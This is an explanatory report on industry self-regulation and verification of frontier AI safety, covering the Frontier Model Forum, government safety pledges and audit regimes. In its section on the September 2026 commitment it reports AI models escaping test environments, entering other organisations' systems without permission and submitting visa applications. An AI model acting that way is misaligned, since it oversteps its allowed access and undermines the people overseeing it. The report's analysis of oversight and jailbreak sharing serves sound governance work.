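# Industry alliances and self-regulatory bodies as a way to verify AI safety and support international rules

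## How industry self-regulation works and what verification requires

In industry self-regulation, an industry writes, checks or enforces the rules for its own conduct, alone or under government supervision. American stockbrokers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators have all set up such arrangements. More recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have formed associations and signed joint pledges. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is an open question whether such arrangements can establish that a company's safety claims are true, whether they lower the risk, and whether governments at home and abroad will adopt the resulting rules.

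In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. That month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own standards body, which would have no government oversight and whose enforcement powers were still undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

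Laws provide some oversight of frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets these developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and empowers government bodies to verify what they disclose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) value the law chiefly for the evidence it should produce for later policy. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, while the federal government is still working through the same questions. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. A survey of American laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the rest is voluntary. For instance, California's SB 813 lets private evaluators earn a state designation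 but does not require developers to hire one. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, wrote in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### Who writes the rule, who checks and who punishes

Four kinds of body come up in this debate, and people often use their names loosely.

| Type of body | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
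|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association, which companies join by choice and fund | The members, jointly | Usually each member, on itself | The association, seldom by more than expulsion |
| Standards body, such as ISO, which publishes agreed requirements | Committees of experts and interested parties | Nobody, until a buyer, certifier or regulator adopts the standard | Nobody, on the same condition |
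| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body with disciplinary power over its members | The organisation, under a government agency's eye | The organisation's own examiners | The organisation, with the agency behind it |
| Independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates | Mostly the government or a standards body | The IVO | The government; the IVO can only issue an unfavourable finding |

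In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals from the heads of three frontier developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for an American-led international forum that certifies both countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the only one of the three proposals that is a form of self-regulation. He prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that governs American brokers, which would start with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market.

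Proposals differ on the last row of the table. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would have a licensed IVO choose which risks to assess. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should instead decide which risks need outside verification, so that the choice does not depend on the evaluator's own outlook. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leans towards giving private bodies more discretion. It proposes that a government license them to write technical standards and monitor compliance, in the hope that competition among them will produce better methods than an agency could prescribe. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see the same danger with auditors, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

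Unless a law backs it, a self-regulatory body has authority only over its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are running, notes that this excludes providers that decline to join, companies that run a model on their own machines, and anyone who modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public.

### Why firms do it, and how it goes wrong

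Goodwill probably explains little of why firms regulate themselves. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) expects shareholders to remove managers who give up profit for the public's benefit, or competitors to drive their firms out of business. In his account, when the public cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one plant hurts every company in the industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe firms in this position as "tarred by the same brush". The careful firms therefore have a reason to raise the standards of the rest.

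Firms also hope to forestall legislation, since an industry that can show lawmakers it polices itself may avoid costlier rules. The remaining motive is competition, which matters greatly in AI because a safeguard can delay a release. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues for shared safety standards partly on the grounds that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. A rule that binds all laboratories removes that disadvantage.

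Every firm in an industry benefits from the industry's good reputation, including free riders that contributed nothing to it. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, observes that companies can enjoy much of what an association wins, such as its lobbying successes, without joining. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups suffer less from this problem, because one or two large members may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so by Olson's reasoning it should suffer less from free riding. But one capable company outside the agreement could cause an accident that discredits the whole industry.

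The other standard failure is adverse selection, in which a body that cannot screen its members attracts the firms with the most to hide. King and Lenox describe how membership can make firms look alike to outsiders and help a careless firm argue, after an accident, that it followed accepted practice. Firms that joined in good faith may also slacken once they are members if nobody inspects them. King and Lenox report evidence of such opportunism in the chemical industry.

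Reducing one of these failures makes the other worse. Low entry requirements bring in firms that would otherwise free-ride, but they also admit poor performers. With strict requirements, membership remains a reliable sign of good performance, but more firms stay outside.

### A worked example

Whether a member gains by breaking its commitments depends on how much it saves, how likely it is to be caught, and how large the penalty is. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a firm 10 units of money. The association has a 0.2 chance of finding out, and its only punishment is expulsion, which costs the firm 20 units. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so the firm gains an average of 6 units by cheating.

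A government backstop is a public authority that can step in, or credibly threaten to, when self-regulation fails. If it raises the loss on detection from 20 to 60, the expected penalty becomes 0.2 × 60 = 12. This exceeds the saving of 10 from not complying, so a company does better by complying.

Better inspection can have the same effect. If the loss stays at 20 but the chance of detection rises to 0.6, the expected penalty is again 12. A body can also raise both, since 0.4 × 30 is 12 as well. But inspection can raise the expected penalty only as far as the loss itself, while a larger punishment can raise it further. If the safeguard cost 25, a firm that stood to lose only 20 would not find compliance worthwhile even if detection were certain.

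A government backstop deters less if firms doubt the government will act. In the example, 40 of the 60 a firm loses on detection comes from the government. If firms think there is a one-in-two chance that the government will act, their expected loss on detection falls to 20 + 20 = 40 and the expected penalty falls to 8, which makes cheating profitable again.

Self-regulatory bodies often have trouble making penalties large enough. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules, which forbid competitors to act together against a rival, often limit the penalties an association can impose. Lenox notes that a member expecting punishment can simply resign, so the association cannot take away more than membership is worth. A firm in financial trouble may also not respond to penalties as expected. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, discusses a model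 by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms that mainly fear failing through poor profits take less care than fully solvent ones. Evans and Gilpatric designed the model for pollution, but an AI laboratory that expects to fail if it releases a product late is in much the same position.

King and Lenox concluded from the chemical industry that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Some scholars think formal penalties matter less, and King and Lenox describe their reasons. Chief executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, shared codes can change what managers regard as normal, and meetings spread know-how that makes safeguards cheaper. In the example, embarrassment would in principle add to the loss, while know-how and new habits would reduce the 10 that a firm gains by cheating. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,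 which King wrote for the Tuck School of Business, adds that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called self-regulation an important first step, but probably not enough without a government able to identify and sanction breaches. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the paper predates all the state laws described above.

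### What verification requires

The chance of detection, 0.2 in the example, depends on verification, in which someone other than the company uses evidence to check whether a safety claim is true. Publishing more information does not replace verification. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so an outsider has to examine them privately and report a conclusion others can rely on.

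Verification first requires a claim precise enough for a test to disprove. "Our model is safe" is too vague to test, so a developer might instead claim that "this version, with this filter switched on, gave working help with the listed cyberattacks in fewer than one in a thousand attempts by trained testers". Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding record the version and components assessed, the permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate the system or are affected by it, and anything the evaluator left out. Rules need the same precision. An inspector cannot measure compliance with a code that asks only for "improvement" and lets each firm decide how much.

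Auditors also need sufficient access. An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote. Brundage and colleagues list what a serious audit may need: the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equated in January 2026 with the best existing practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. Developers have real secrets, which confidentiality agreements or controlled reading rooms can protect. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to a neutral arbitrator,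 so that the company being audited doesn't have the final say.

It is hard to find evaluators who are both qualified and independent. Qualified evaluators are few, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and the contractors they already use. Many share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter. A company that pays its evaluator creates a conflict of interest, and one that invites an evaluator in without paying can still restrict what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. An industry could set up some of these measures itself. *Beyond Training* finds that pure self-regulation lacks the trusted third party that verification needs, but acknowledges that a consortium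 might supply one by establishing accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

Last, the evaluator has to report honestly, and the company must not be able to suppress the result. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to list what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess for lack of information. They treat "insufficient evidence" as a proper verdict. If reports could leave out what was not assessed, a company would gain by withholding evidence.

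### Before release and in use

A pre-release check covers one version of a model, in a test setting, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. After release, the developer updates the model, customers connect it to their own software and data, and users find uses that no one tested. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that a finding should not automatically carry over to a new version or setting. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside evaluator.

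Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Matters that change slowly, such as governance, could get a thorough review at intervals, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes daily.

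Checking a model in use also takes different evidence, such as operating logs, complaints and incident records. These records, if anyone collects them, are held by the organisations that deploy the model, such as hospitals and banks, which usually don't belong to an association of AI developers. The association can open its members' laboratories to an inspector, but to get evidence from use it needs either the consent of those organisations or a law that requires them to provide it.

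Checking AI systems only at release would miss some risks. The AI Security Institute reports that risks now emerge during development, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover systems that companies run only internally.

### Four questions to ask of any such body

Anyone judging a body that offers to vouch for AI safety can ask who sets the rules, who checks compliance and with what access, what happens after a failure, and who outside the body accepts the results. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Even a thorough inspection certifies very little if the rule is vague, and companies that break a strict rule face almost no expected penalty if nobody inspects them, however large the fine.

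A self-regulatory body also needs legitimacy, meaning that those affected, including other states, accept its right to make rules. The arithmetic above does not account for this. A body's findings are useful abroad only if foreign regulators or customers will rely on them, and people who had no part in making the rules may see little reason to. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, agreed in September 2026 that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. "The dispute is over who writes them," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Even a body that inspected its members scrupulously could lack legitimacy if outside companies and countries saw its rules as a barrier to entry.

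## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association devoted to the safety of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023 and named Chris Meserole as its executive director that October. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were still its only members in June 2026, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. All six are American, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

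The Forum has three mandates: to identify good safety practices and help develop standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. These mandates do not include checking on its own members. The Forum focuses on severe dangers to the public, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Members, money and control

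The Forum is a small trade association, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. It does not lobby and is funded by members' fees, according to its *Our mission*. Its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, covers July 2023 to June 2024 and shows $2 million in dues and about $1 million in spending, a fifth of it on legal fees. Meserole had no staff until March 2024. Revenue reached $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

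Each voting member appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six, one from each company, and four of them work in policy or global affairs. The Forum's tax return lists four of the five directors at the time as independent, but in American tax filings "independent" means roughly that the organisation does not pay them. Directors must disclose financial interests and family ties every year, but the developers still choose the people who run the Forum, which is the larger conflict of interest. In 2023 the founders promised in the Forum's *Our purpose* to create an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The annual report lists no such board.

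To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. For this purpose, the Forum counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This test is deliberately loose, so that companies slightly behind the leaders can join. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page listed the other conditions. A company had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and publish its guidelines for handling them. It had to give evidence that it reviewed its models' safety throughout their life, and that a review could delay or stop a release. It also had to support outside evaluations and independent research, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

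These conditions would keep out a company with no safety process. But the applicant supplies the evidence, and the conditions don't set a standard for how well a review must work or a date for reassessment. A member could loosen its reviews a year after joining and still meet the conditions.

### Briefs and technical reports

Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. They come from four workstreams, which cover biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond.

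The biology group brings together experts from inside and outside the member companies. In December 2024 it published a classification of biological safety tests, by method and by subject. A brief in March 2025 sorted test results into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another brief, in May 2025, described an emerging agreement on when a model's biological abilities call for further testing or stronger safeguards.

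The Forum's security work began in July 2024 with an account of how companies were protecting their systems. By June 2026 it had moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Meserole summarises a brief on agents as dividing their security into four layers: the model, the software built around it, the environment where it runs, and the outside tools it can use. Four technical reports in 2025 covered safety frameworks, including how to assess capabilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to apply and how to use third-party assessors. A fifth report, in February 2026, covered advanced cyber risks.

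This work matters for verification, which needs precise claims. If six companies define a dangerous biological capability in six different ways, nobody can compare their results. Common definitions reduce that problem, and people who build the models are well placed to write them. But the definitions are only guidance, and each company decides whether to adopt one and whether its own model meets it.

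### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, which the annual report describes as a $12 million initiative. The four founding companies set up the fund in late 2023 with philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn.

| Round | Recipients | Amount | Main subjects |
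|---|---|---|---|
| First, begun April 2024 | 12 | $4 million | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, synthetic content |

The AI Safety Fund invited the first group of researchers to apply and would pay only for work on models already in use, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose from more than 100 proposals in the second round.

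One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many built around original photographs and micrographs, measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. These had not yet been released, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

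Tests like these may be the Forum's most useful contribution to verification. A regulator can run the virology test on a released model and compare the result with the developer's claim. However, the first round covered only deployed models, so it excluded those still in development or used only inside a company.

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, originally managed the fund, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An association run by the developers now decides who gets these grants to study the developers' models. Nothing in the record suggests that the Forum has favoured friendly researchers, but outside management gave better protection against such favouritism.

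### Sharing information between rivals

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or corrupted training data.
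- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. A member might pass on who the attackers are or how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and only other members receive the information. Competitors who exchange sensitive information risk breaking antitrust law, so the Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers settling what the agreement would cover and how to protect participants. The Forum had already tried sharing on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

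In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of material the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Legal and technical arrangements kept the exchanges confidential and protected intellectual property. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve legitimate research or an attack.

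The update does not state how many reports members exchanged, how many companies contributed, or how quickly companies fixed flaws after learning of them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the six companies exchange warnings every day or have done so only a handful of times.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor violates their terms of service by training its own model on their models' outputs. Meserole treats this as a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, which gives the companies an obvious reason to cooperate against an outsider. It is harder for a company to tell a rival about a weakness in its own model, and the public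 record does not show how often members do so.

### Does the Forum verify anything?

The Forum has published no evidence that it inspects its members. Its annual report mentions no inspections, and its publications list includes no report on an individual company. There is also no record of it sanctioning or expelling a member, and all six companies known to have joined were still members in June 2026. Members may well pressure one another in private, but governments and customers cannot rely on this because they have no way to observe it.

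In the worked example above, the association had a 0.2 chance of discovering a broken commitment. The Forum's chance is probably much lower because, without inspections, it would depend on a confession, a leak or someone else's investigation. An expelled company would lose some reputation and its access to the shared warnings. Losing that access may come to matter less, because the Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Wider sharing would probably make AI safer, since a jailbreak found in one model may work on another, but it would also give members less to lose from expulsion.

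There is a reasonable case for an association without these powers. A company that finds a dangerous flaw will probably tell rivals or governments sooner if they cannot fine it or publicise the news. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in its May brief on information sharing and incidents, describes a developer informally briefing an agency on a new capability or on early results from attempts to break its own safeguards. A company facing penalties might wait until the results were final and its lawyers had read them. An association without formal procedures can also work quickly. The Forum published its biological threshold less than two years after its launch, in a field where the tests were still new.

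The Forum's members fund it, appoint its directors and supply most of its information about them. No outsider is responsible for checking whether its guidance changes what they do. King and Lenox's findings on the chemical industry are a reason to worry about this arrangement. Membership may also be misleading, because a legislator who hears that a company met the Forum's safety conditions could easily mistake this for an independent finding, when the company selected the evidence itself.

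The need for candour is a strong reason not to punish companies for reporting jailbreaks under the information-sharing agreement, but a much weaker reason for having nobody check whether they follow their published safety frameworks. A separate body could do that checking while the Forum keeps its information exchange confidential.

### Testimony to Congress and the plan for another body

Meserole's testimony of 4 June 2026 shows how the Forum sees its own role. New models' ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed many policymakers that spring, and he argued that it should have surprised nobody. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. At the start of 2026 the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%.

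He also conceded that policymakers had known relatively little about this trend. That is awkward for the Forum, which has a mandate to share information with governments and whose director says he joined because he expected a need for such channels. Any official can read the Forum's public briefs, but its agreement on threats and capabilities covers only the companies.

Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, in keeping with the Forum's rule against lobbying, but he did make requests. He wanted clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about distillation. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. His written testimony contains no proposal for inspecting developers. He urged lawmakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's and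 those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. He thought this would be faster and more effective than building new institutions.

Less than four months later, three of the Forum's four founders were planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan suggests that these companies want something the Forum does not provide, though it does not contradict Meserole, who had been talking about channels for information. Stan writes that the new body's expected tasks include setting standards for testing models before release and certifying outside auditors.

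A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new body. The planners of the new organisation had not yet decided whether it would test models itself.

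## Safety pledges made to governments and how well companies kept them

The Frontier Model Forum's members make their promises mainly to one another, but several had already made promises to a government in July 2023, five days before the Forum launched. A government can put more pressure on companies than a trade association can, because it can pass laws, withdraw contracts or prosecute. But it first has to find out that a company has broken a pledge, and none of the four main joint pledges made between 2023 and 2026 sets a penalty for breaking it.

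| Pledge | Companies | Promises that are easiest to check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Publish reports on new models; give outsiders a way to report flaws | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Engage an outside auditor; put a board committee in charge of oversight | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
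| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 5 | Mostly general aims, such as keeping humans in control | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first pledge, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. In its September 2023 fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the administration presented the pledge as a stopgap, with companies taking steps "now" while the government worked on regulation.

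Each company made eight promises. It would have people inside and outside the company try to break its new models, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. It would give outsiders a way to report flaws, help users recognise sound and images made by AI, and publish reports on what its models could and could not do. The last two promises were to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

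Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a model, but almost any research budget could count as giving priority to societal risks. Promises about particular models also applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a model without having promised to test it.

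Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into narrower criteria and gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weight security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

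The scores measure public disclosure, which can differ a good deal from private conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully gets zero if it publishes nothing about how it does so, perhaps because a description would help thieves. Another could get full marks for a good published policy that its engineers ignore. Large companies may also outscore smaller ones that take equal care, because they have staff to write such reports. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how secure the laboratories were. It is much better evidence that, two years after the companies promised to protect their weights, the public still could not tell whether most of them had. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

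Compliance with an accord on election deepfakes was also hard to verify. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies promised to help stop deceptive AI-generated content from misleading voters that year, and others joined later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had reported taking various steps, but the accord did not require them to report in a common form or allow independent checks. A platform could report that it had labelled AI-generated videos without disclosing what share it had missed. The review came after the elections, too late to correct any failures it found.

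### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments obtained the next pledge at their AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its signatories came from a wider range of countries than those of the other pledges. They included the main American developers, Elon Musk's xAI, Zhipu AI of China, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

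Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this is the strongest promise in any of the four pledges. Companies could leave details out of the published framework if disclosing them would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information.

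The February deadline made it possible to see which companies were late. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, which would leave eight of the twenty eventual signatories without one. Some of the companies that did publish had not finished their frameworks by the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, promised a revised version within three months, and released one in August.

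Stelling and colleagues then graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria were far more demanding than the Seoul pledge, so the low scores do not show that any company broke it. However, companies generally failed to specify which capabilities would make them pause development, and without that, their promise in Seoul to stop at an intolerable risk has little force.

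Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to establish, and most of the public evidence concerns documentation. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, since the company had described the early version as experimental. No one was responsible for settling the question, so the two sides continued to disagree.

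Even so, Seoul had a lasting effect. Before 2024, only a few developers had written such frameworks. The frameworks later became common enough for the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 to build on them. A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a weak document, but researchers could then compare it with others, and lawmakers could require something better.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

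A second White House pledge followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went outside the environments meant to contain them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By then, several developers were calling for a slower pace of development.

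On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a single page of commitments at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one. The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI of any kind.

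The text calls for "four layers of controls and audits". The wording of most of it appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
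2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

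The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and good practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Mascellino notes that the signatories committed to them regardless.

This structure is similar to the one in banks, where business units, internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee check one another. In 2023 and 2024 the companies promised to test their models and describe their plans. They have now gone further by promising to let an outsider judge whether their controls work.

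But the outside auditor checks only whether controls operate "as intended", and each company decides what it intends. If a laboratory sets its monitoring system to flag a model's attempts to reach the internet only after the tenth attempt, and the system reliably does so, an auditor could report that the control works, even if the rule is unwise. Auditors can expose controls that a company has described but not put in place, which would be valuable after the accidents of 2026, but on this wording alone they cannot hold two companies to the same level of safety.

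The four layers also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. The reports go to the board committee. That could still change a company's behaviour, because directors who have received a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. The effect depends on how freely the directors can act. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

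### The task force and its deadlines

In October the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took its first action, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. An Anthropic incident prompted the instruction. According to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

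The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, but did not explain what they would do about either. At its formal meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

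Two projects that began that month bear directly on the pledge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

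A reporting system could fix one of the accord's main weaknesses, which is that its four layers pass bad news up to a company's directors but do not guarantee that it goes any further. However, a developer that fears punishment may report late, a risk the Frontier Model Forum avoids by having no penalties. The system's success will depend largely on whether the government treats developers that report problems promptly more leniently than those that conceal them.

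The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, now listed in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from a White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create an in-house group that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
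| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, which would check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are the easiest to check in any of the pledges. On 1 January, a journalist can ask a company who its auditor is. But the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They must also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor may at first have little to measure against, although one hired early could help a company see where its draft standards are too loose. And, as Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire a reputable firm on 31 December, fully meet its obligation,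 and still have no completed audit a year later.

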